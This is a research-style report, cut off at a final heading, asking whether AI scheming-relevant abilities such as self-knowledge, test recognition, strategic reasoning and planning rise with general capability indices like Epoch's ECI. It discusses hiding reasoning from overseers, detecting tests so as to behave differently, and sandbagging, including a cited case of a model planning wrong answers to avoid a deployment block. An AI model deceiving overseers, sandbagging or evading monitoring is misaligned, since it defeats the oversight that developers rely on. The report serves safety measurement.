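# Do Scheming-Relevant Capabilities Simply Track General Capability?

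## What the question is and how it can be measured

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while deceiving them about it. Developers test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, but both safeguards depend on the system behaving similarly when it is not observed, which a scheming system would not do. It is hard to measure directly how close present systems are to scheming successfully. Progress in areas such as mathematics and programming can indicate this indirectly, but only if the abilities that scheming requires improve along with general capability.

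### Scheming, and what it takes to do it well

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a report led by the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets three conditions for scheming: the system's objectives differ from those its developers intended, it conceals them from human oversight, and it pursues them through multi-step plans. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, requires only misaligned goals and concealment. The annotation guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, adds the condition that the goal must be a long-term one of self-protection or gaining power. These differences matter little for a question about abilities, because hiding a small unintended goal takes the same skills as hiding a large one, though perhaps not at the same level.

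Competent scheming is scheming skilful enough to succeed against real oversight. An agent that writes in visible notes that it will mislead its supervisor is scheming, but anyone who reads the notes can stop it. Balesni and colleagues grade the reasoning behind scheming by how hard it is to catch. Visible reasoning is easy for a human or another AI system to spot in the output. Obfuscated reasoning is disguised in the output, for instance in a code or in words with non-standard meanings. Hidden reasoning happens where overseers can't read it, in an unmonitored scratchpad or inside the neural network.

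The reasoning has two steps, whatever its form. The system must first realise that someone with opposing goals can use oversight to influence whether it achieves its own. It must then choose a response and carry it out: play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the other party's goals. Doing this well requires four abilities, called the scheming-relevant capabilities.

Self-knowledge is a model's knowledge of its own abilities and behaviour. A scheming system without it would attempt deceptions it could not succeed at. Self-knowledge is part of situational awareness, which covers a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between having knowledge and using it with a hypothetical Brad Pitt who has amnesia. He reads in a newspaper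 that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine but does nothing about it, because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. A language model could likewise know in detail how developers train and test language models and apply none of it to itself.

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is the ability to tell a test from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode until they were over. Engineers programmed this behaviour, and the software had no understanding. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue that it is enough for a system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

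Strategic reasoning means working out what other parties know, want and will do, and choosing accordingly. A house buyer who hides her top price from the seller is reasoning strategically. Planning means putting many steps in the right order and carrying them out, as a cook does to get four hot dishes to the table at eight o'clock. The two often go together, but the cook has no opponent to reason about, and a good bluff may take only one step.

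### Ability and propensity

None of these abilities makes a system scheme. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks so as to get the most work done, but favours a certain gender or age. Its assignments will be poor because of that tendency, not because it lacks skill.

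The two also behave differently as quantities. More of an ability does not hurt, so the standard model of test scores lets the chance of success climb steadily with ability $\theta$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. A propensity can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average value, $15. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless takes the chance of $500, which is worth $5 on average. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that the system succeeds only when its propensity is within a certain range.

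Balesni and colleagues write the risk from scheming as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will})$$

This report asks whether a model's ability to scheme, $P(\text{can scheme})$, tracks its general capability. Whether better models scheme more often is a separate question about propensity, with its own evidence.

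Ability is harder to separate from inclination in an experiment than on paper, because researchers can only measure ability through behaviour. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, took a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent the model's deployment. It planned to submit some wrong answers, then concluded that the test was probably meant to assess its ethics, and answered correctly. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on ability. If sandbagging occurs, it is probably most common in the models with the most scheming-relevant ability, and it would make the link with general capability look weaker at the top than it is. Conversely, a model that never schemes in an experiment may lack the ability rather than the inclination. How often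 models deceive is weak evidence of how well they could, unless the experimenters have pushed them to try.

### Four meanings of "tracking"

A general capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

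Suppose that a few dozen models each have an ECI score and a score on a test of planning. The weakest claim is that both scores put the models in the same order, which may mean very little. In a primary school, height and vocabulary put the pupils in much the same order because older pupils are taller and know more words. Likewise, Epoch AI warns in an analysis of correlations between benchmarks that almost any benchmark will rank models similarly if they were released far apart in time. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and over such a span any ability that has improved at all will appear to follow general capability.

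A stricter claim is that among models released within the same few months, those with a higher ECI also plan better. This is harder to test because each period has few models, and the gaps between them are small enough that noise in the scores can change their order.

Forecasters often need something else, that both scores improve at the *same pace*. Agreement in order does not give them that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, which consists of machine-learning problems on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract grid puzzles. For each of them Epoch has fitted the rising curve shown above, and the curves predict these scores:

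| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Three models with these ECI values rank in the same order in both columns, but from the weakest to the strongest, the WeirdML score rises by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 47. A model needs about 35 ECI points to get from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. These curves guarantee the same order, and real scores scatter around them, but even for real scores, knowing the order of models doesn't tell us how quickly scores rise with ECI. If ARC-AGI were a test of evaluation awareness, someone who knew only that it ordered models as the ECI does could not tell whether the next ten points of ECI would bring a small or a large gain.

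Pace is also the hardest of these properties to interpret, because it depends on the test's design. Scores on a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard will rise quickly when models reach that level, while scores on one that mixes easy and hard tasks will rise slowly, even if both draw on the same ability. A difference in pace is therefore weaker evidence for separate abilities than it looks.

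The strongest claim is causal, that training which raises general capability also raises scheming-relevant capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are unrelated and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Scores from finished models cannot settle the causal claim because they would look roughly the same in both worlds. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, such as training a model on one ability and testing it on another.

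### Three statistical tools

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same models in the same order. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). To compute it, list each model's place on both scores and take the difference $d$ between the two places. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the ECI and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a planning test, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Epoch AI uses ranks instead of raw scores because scores level off as models approach the top of a benchmark, so the relationship between scores on two benchmarks is rarely linear.

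The problem of dates appears in an example with nine models, three from each of three generations. Every model in a later generation beats every model in an earlier one on both scores, but within each generation the order on the planning test is the reverse of the order on the ECI. In ECI order, the models' ranks on the planning test are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 9, 8, 7. Then $\sum d^2 = 24$ and $\rho = 1 - 144/720$, which is again 0.8, although the correlation within each generation is −1.

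*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks really measure general capability, uses a human comparison to show what counts as a high correlation. Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.8. The paper treats any correlation below 0.4 as low.

The first principal component condenses a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, into one number per model. The analyst first rescales every column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more because of its units. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled columns that varies most across models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. With two benchmarks,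 each model is a dot on a chart. If the dots form a long, thin cloud, the component is the line along its length, and a model's score is its position on that line.

How much of the variation such a number captures depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. For two rescaled benchmarks with an ordinary correlation of $r$, where $r$ is not negative, the component accounts for a share $(1+r)/2$ of the variation. That share is 90% if $r$ is 0.8 but only 50% if $r$ is 0, no better than using one benchmark alone. Ren and colleagues use the component as their measure of general capability and then compute its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A large first component reflects the models and benchmarks in the table, and would appear in both the contingent world and the deep one. The residual is the part of a benchmark score that the general score fails to predict. An ECI of 150 predicts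 72% on ARC-AGI, so a model at 150 that scores 60% has a residual of −12 points. An ability that developed independently of general capability would leave large, systematic residuals.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two classes, and its natural use here is to measure test recognition. Researchers can show a model a mixture of transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and ask it for the probability that each comes from a test. Suppose the model gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three test transcripts, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 to three real ones. There are nine ways to pair a test transcript with a real one, and the test transcript has the higher number in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers can get the same result by lowering the threshold for calling a transcript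 a test step by step, plotting the share of tests caught against the share of real transcripts wrongly flagged, and measuring the area under the resulting curve, which gives the measure its name.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks transcripts by their probability of being tests, so a model that gives every transcript 0.95 has an AUROC of 0.5. This makes AUROC a measure of ability. How often a model remarks unprompted that it seems to be in a test is a propensity, and a model that cannot tell tests from real use may still do it often.

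## The view that one general ability raises all the others

In a deep world, one general ability is behind every score, so the four scheming-relevant capabilities need no separate explanation. Self-knowledge, test recognition, strategic reasoning and planning all draw on that ability, and they improve when training improves it. People who hold this view can point to what these capabilities consist of and to how closely scores on existing benchmarks correlate.

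### Situational awareness as general knowledge applied to oneself

The argument about what the abilities consist of comes from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). They observe that language models already have a great deal of factual knowledge but do not reliably apply it. To do well on a wide range of real tasks, a model must get better at picking out the relevant facts. Some of those facts are about the model itself, because text on the internet describes at length what neural networks are and how people use them. They describe situational awareness as the skill of identifying which general knowledge is about the model and its present circumstances, and using it to decide what to do. They expect the most capable models to get better at this over time.

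Suppose a company starts using a new model to handle its customer emails. The model's training text contains the general fact that companies watch new software closely in its first weeks. If the model works out that it is new software, it can conclude that someone is probably reading its emails now. A doctor reasons the same way when she knows that a drug harms people with weak kidneys, learns from a blood test that her patient has weak kidneys, and prescribes something else. If she reliably makes such inferences about patients, she needs no extra skill to make them about herself.

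But the doctor also needs to know that the blood test is hers. The amnesiac Brad Pitt of the previous section lacks this kind of knowledge about himself. The argument therefore depends on whether a model learns facts about itself (that it is a language model, which one it is, and what setting it is in) as easily as it learns other facts. Ngo and colleagues treat such self-knowledge as a matter of degree. A model with advanced self-knowledge would know how its supervisors will respond to what it does, which algorithms and data its developers probably used to train it, and how people might deploy other copies of it.

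They also give a reason why training would push models in this direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. A model that can judge what it knows can give calibrated answers, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. A model that can judge its own abilities can choose the course of action it is more likely to complete. Both skills should lead to higher ratings on many tasks unrelated to scheming.

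A revision of the paper added two small tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In the first, GPT-4 answered questions about its own architecture and training that earlier researchers had put to models with inconclusive results. It got 85% right without seeing any worked examples. In the second, it judged whether news articles could have been part of its training data, and it classified every article correctly. When Ngo and colleagues removed the dates, GPT-4 still used clues such as a person holding a different job from the one they held in its training data. This is the kind of inference the argument describes, since it combines general knowledge of who held which job with one fact about the model, the date its training data ended. But the researchers prompted GPT-4 in both tests, and the concern is mainly about models that use such knowledge unprompted. Results from one model also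 cannot show that the skill rises with general ability.

The argument fits some parts of self-knowledge better than others. A model can learn from its training text how developers test language models, but not how well it will do at long division, because the text was written before the model existed. It has to learn that from its own training, and here the point about rewards is weaker support for a single general ability than it seems. If models know their own limits because developers reward calibrated answers, a developer who rewarded other things could end up with a capable model that misjudges its limits. Ngo and colleagues did not need to settle this, because they wanted to show that future systems would have situational awareness, however it arose. But how it arises matters a good deal for whether it tracks general capability.

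### Extending the argument to strategy and planning

Ngo and colleagues make the argument from applied knowledge only for situational awareness. Among the other scheming-relevant capabilities, it extends best to test recognition. Tests have recognisable features, such as invented company names or a tidy problem with one right answer, and a model that spots them in its current task is again applying general knowledge to its own case.

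It also works fairly well for strategic reasoning. Knowing how people will respond to one's behaviour, which Ngo and colleagues already count as situational awareness, is a large part of what strategic reasoning requires. An accountant who knows what auditors look for, and knows that an auditor will read her report, has most of what she needs to decide what to leave out. She must also allow for an auditor who expects omissions and looks for them first. Anticipating the auditor's expectations is less obviously a matter of knowledge, although she would do it badly without knowing a lot about auditors.

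Planning fits least well. Knowledge helps a planner predict what each step will lead to, but it doesn't keep a long series of steps in order. A chess player who knows every opening can still blunder later in the game. Ngo and colleagues make a different argument for planning. They say that planning towards a goal is often an efficient way to get a lot out of limited data, and that it matters most in tasks where early steps affect much later ones. They therefore expect developers to build networks that can plan, and training to make the networks do so. They cite an experiment with a simple car-racing game, in which networks trained only on rewards learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product. In another experiment, planning that a network had learned on easier problems carried over to harder ones.

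These results make it plausible that planning can arise from training aimed at something else. But the argument only gives a reason for planning and general capability to improve during the same years. It doesn't show that planning is general capability applied to a particular kind of task.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

If one ability lies behind all of these skills, a single number per model should predict its score on any test reasonably well. The ECI is an attempt to find such a number using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, which is its ECI, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Putting these in place of $\theta$, $b$ and $a$ in the logistic curve given earlier gives the model's expected score on the benchmark, which is 50%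 when ability equals difficulty.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model scored 60% on both, the ability implied by each score would be the difficulty plus $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ divided by the slope. This gives $145.4 + 0.405/0.08 = 150.5$ on WeirdML and $145.4 + 0.405/0.21 = 147.3$ on ARC-AGI. No single ability yields 60% on both, so the fitted ability is the value that minimizes the squared errors, about 147.8. At that ability, the curves predict 55% on WeirdML and 62% on ARC-AGI, leaving residuals of +5 and −2 points. The fitted ability is closer to the ARC-AGI value because ARC-AGI scores change faster with ability, so the same error in ability produces a larger error in the predicted score.

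Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so the fit must estimate them together with the abilities. This is possible because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and chose the values that minimised the squared errors. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the scale are little help in judging which of two models is more able.

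The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, yet the estimated ability of the best models rises in nearly a straight line over time. In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, the highest value is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from later that month, puts the frontier at 167. The fitted curves predict that a model at 167 would score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 85% on WeirdML.

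Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this feature gained only 6 points a year. If the change in training method behind reasoning models improved a general ability, one would expect the whole index to rise faster, as it did. However, Ho and colleagues think that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where working through a problem helps most, so the index may have sped up more than general ability did.

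### How much one number predicts

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity. To check how much this simplification loses, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in a set of scores that the predictions account for. The average $R^2$ was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The predictions were fitted to these same scores, so $R^2$ here measures how well one number summarises known results rather than how well it would predict new ones.

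A harder check used the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured it for a number of models, and it was not an input to the fit. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of these models to find the straight line that links ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest for validation, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, gave 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

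The comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, is more surprising. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so a programming benchmark should predict the time horizon well, but it did worse than the general number and worse than guessing the average. Six single benchmarks did better than the general number, but each had data on at most 13 models, about half as many as the general number had. The general number's result is the best evidence in the paper for a general ability. Its main weakness is that the index already covers the abilities involved, chiefly programming and reasoning.

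Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified than its general score predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies train for different things, and Epoch AI's principal component analysis of nearly the same data also found a second dimension on which models differ. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

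### How closely benchmarks agree with one another

Rank correlations measure how well benchmarks agree without fitting any curves. Epoch AI chose benchmarks so that every pair had at least five models in common, then correlated each pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73, a little below the 0.8 between the SAT and the ACT. The write-up is inconsistent about the number of benchmarks, giving both 17 and 15. Its summary reports a correlation of 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs across categories, but its description of the method reverses the two figures. The summary is probably right, because two mathematics tests should agree at least as well as a mathematics test and a coding test, and because Epoch AI concludes that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

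On that reading, a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark, as we would expect if there were one general ability. However, individual correlations can be based on very few models. If two benchmarks ordered five models at random, their rank correlation would be 0.8 or higher one time in fifteen. Epoch AI acknowledges that a wide spread of release dates also raises the correlations.

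The correlations with the ECI itself look more impressive, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These benchmarks are inputs to the index, though, so some agreement is built in. To see how much the figure adds, take 15 benchmarks that all correlate with one another at 0.73 and use their plain average as the index. Each benchmark then correlates with the average at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+14\times 0.73}{15}} \approx 0.865$$

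This formula is for ordinary rather than rank correlations, and the ECI is not a plain average, but the result is close to 0.90. The high median therefore mostly follows from the 0.73 and is not separate evidence. The overlap alone would not produce a figure like 0.90, since the same calculation gives 0.26 for benchmarks with nothing in common. The low end of the range is more informative, because at least one benchmark correlates with the index at only 0.46 even though its own scores helped to determine the index.

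### What the view predicts for a new test of self-knowledge

None of these figures comes from a test designed to measure a scheming-relevant capability. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent what AI systems can do, the benchmarks behind the ECI fall into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps, require some planning. The other three scheming-relevant capabilities have no cluster, and the index appears to include few or no tests of them. This is unsurprising, since Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and customers don't pay for a model that can tell when it is being tested. The gap is harmless if one general ability raises all the others, because a general index then measures these capabilities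 indirectly. Otherwise, the index could rise for years and we would learn little about them.

A new test of self-knowledge would help to decide between these possibilities. Researchers could ask each model which of several hundred tasks it will get right, have it attempt them, and score its forecasts from 0 to 100%. If the test correlates with existing benchmarks as strongly as they correlate with one another, its correlation with the plain average of the 15 benchmarks above should be about $0.73/0.865$, or 0.84. This estimate holds only for a set of models with a similar spread of release dates. A correlation of 0.3 would be hard to reconcile with the view unless the test were very noisy.

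The scores should also lie near a logistic curve. The test's difficulty and slope don't follow from the view, so researchers would have to estimate them from the first models that take it. If models with an ECI of 140 and 150 score 30% and 50%, the difficulty is 150 and the slope about 0.085. The curve then gives testable predictions for other models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, which Epoch AI puts at 158.7 and 143.6, should score about 68% and 37%. Similar scores for both would count against the view. OpenAI released them twelve days apart in the spring of 2026, so their release dates could not explain a large gap. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all lie between 161.1 and 162.5, with intervals about six points wide, so a test that put them in a different order would provide almost no evidence.

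With two such tests, researchers could put self-knowledge on the ECI scale itself. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each requiring at least two benchmarks and scaled to match the general index. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. If one general ability raises all the others, a self-knowledge index built this way should stay within a few points of the general index for most models, and the gaps should not consistently favour one company's models or one training method.

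## The view that each ability depends on its own training

In a deep world, a general capability index rises because one underlying ability improves. The index could rise just as steadily in a contingent world, where developers train each ability separately because customers want them all. It would then be an average of many separate improvements, and a poor guide to abilities that nobody trains, which may include self-knowledge and test recognition.

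### What remains after the first component

The first evidence for this view comes from a principal component analysis that Epoch AI ran on the data behind the ECI. The analysis included only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI used each model's best score across reasoning settings and estimated missing scores from similar models.

The first principal component explained about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the dozen benchmarks with the largest weights, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

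The next component has both positive and negative weights. The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, has a weight of 0.42, and OSWorld, in which a model operates a desktop computer, has 0.35. VideoMME, a set of questions about videos, has −0.35, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath has −0.26. A model scores high on this component if it is better at practical computer work, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its general capability. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

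Epoch AI tested whether chance could explain these components by comparing them with the components of random data of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis. The general component was far larger than chance would produce, Claudiness was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI still thinks Claudiness is real, mainly because it matches what people know of Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that work apparently did not carry over to advanced mathematics, where its models were unexceptional. This evidence is thin and comes from models of 2024 and 2025. On the other hand, filling in missing scores with those of similar models probably hides some real differences between models.

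### Why both worlds produce the same table

Epoch AI gives a historical example of each world. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo came to play go better than any human but could do nothing else, as in a contingent world. Some years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as in a deep world.

A simple calculation shows why a table of benchmark scores can't reveal which world it comes from. Let a model's score on benchmark $b$ be $x_b = g + e_b$, where $g$ is the same for all benchmarks and $e_b$ varies independently from one benchmark to the next. If every $e_b$ varies by the same amount, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

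$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

In a deep world, $g$ is the model's general ability and $e_b$ is its luck on one benchmark. In a contingent world, $g$ is the effort the developer spreads over all abilities and $e_b$ is its extra effort on one of them. If $g$ has three times the variance of $e_b$, the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.75 in both worlds. This is close to the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks.

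The two worlds differ when nobody trains an ability. In a deep world, the ability's score still contains $g$, so it correlates with the other benchmarks at about 0.75, whereas in a contingent world the score contains only $e_b$ and the correlation is about zero.

Epoch AI proposes a test like this, using a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training. It expects two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so the well-known ones are not a representative sample. A test of evaluation awareness would partly avoid the first difficulty, because developers have little reason to train that ability on purpose, although they may do so by accident.

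Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for a contingent world than Claudiness, presumably because a developer that could improve everything at once would have less need to buy specialised data. But training in such environments may generalise well, and then the spending would fit a deep world too.

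### An index with four abilities

If abilities are separate, several numbers per model should predict benchmark scores better than one number. Researchers tested this in August 2026 by refitting the index with four abilities per model and adding groups of people as test-takers.

The people were the reason for the change. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI, but highly educated people working outside their own field score only 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability cannot produce both results, because the test-taker with more of it must have the higher expected score on every benchmark. In the refit, the expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

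$$c_b + \frac{1-c_b}{1+e^{-(a_{b1}\theta_{m1}+a_{b2}\theta_{m2}+a_{b3}\theta_{m3}+a_{b4}\theta_{m4}-d_b)}}$$

The four $\theta$ values are the test-taker's abilities, and the $a$ values are the benchmark's weights on them. $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $c_b$ is the score that guessing would give.

The researchers named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that draw on it almost exclusively:

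| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ |

To compare the fits, they estimated the probability of each score given all the others and summed the logarithms. The four-axis index's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-axis index's, a large gain relative to the standard error of 33.

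It is much less clear what the four axes are. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The researchers then required that experts be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members, but the runs still split. They converged on one set of axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places, mostly on the agentic axis. With three axes, the runs did not converge even under both assumptions.

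The gain in prediction hardly depends on these assumptions, since the four-axis index without them was only about 107 behind the final version. So one number per test-taker loses information that several numbers keep. Some of that information probably concerns how people differ from models, which is little evidence about whether models differ from one another in several ways. The Legacy QA axis may also reflect only the age of its tests rather than a separate ability, since nobody has run those tests on a current model. Of the scheming-relevant capabilities, these axes come close to covering only planning, through the long tasks on the agentic axis.

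### How many abilities the factor studies find

Factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, splits each benchmark score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, then looks for common factors only in the shared part. Psychologists have long used it to study human intelligence, and researchers who applied it to language models have reached quite different answers.

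*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a dominant general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the skill of predicting the next word. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. Two later analyses again found one factor: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), which studied a July 2026 leaderboard.

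| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for counting factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

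All three studies that used parallel analysis found one factor, and the two that used other rules found more. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does, and with 44 benchmarks and only 60 models, some components will meet that threshold by chance. The Hull method balances fit against simplicity. But the choice of rule can't fully explain the difference, because Kaiser's rule also gives one factor in Zhu's data.

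Ilić and Gignac's "one factor" result also needs a qualification. A statistical model with a single factor fitted their data poorly, and the fit became acceptable only after they added a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. That factor had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the size of a language model, measured in parameters, compared with 0.62 for the general factor. The three factors reported by Burnell and colleagues should be treated with even more caution, because the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

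The ADeLe Team, which rates models on 18 abilities fixed in advance, argues that these studies disagree mainly because the models change and the sets of tests are too narrow. An ability can show up as a factor only if models differ in it, so the analysis will miss an ability that nearly every model of a generation has, or that nearly none has. For example, if no model in a study could recognise tests, the study would find no factor for test recognition, even if models in the next generation differed widely in it. A factor also needs several tests that share it, so one new test of self-knowledge could not produce a factor of its own.

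Zhu's study shows that a benchmark can contain extra information without forming a factor. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid work and practical tasks, the plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain was unlikely to be chance, and it also appeared on average for the other eight benchmarks. It reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted these scores less well. Because the average accounts for most of the predictable variation, this is at best modest support for separate abilities.

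*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the general component changes over time. On five benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% among the four models that came later. Krakauer suggests that developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, then began to specialise in reasoning, tools and code. If each ability depends on its own training, this is roughly the pattern we would expect once developers' priorities diverged. But the groups of models are tiny, and parallel analysis never confirmed a second factor.

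Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against one another. After he subtracted the general component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. If five benchmarks all correlate equally with one another, removing their common component leaves correlations of $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, whether or not models trade one ability for another. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53), so there may be groups of related abilities underneath the general one.

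### Some abilities may follow the index and others not

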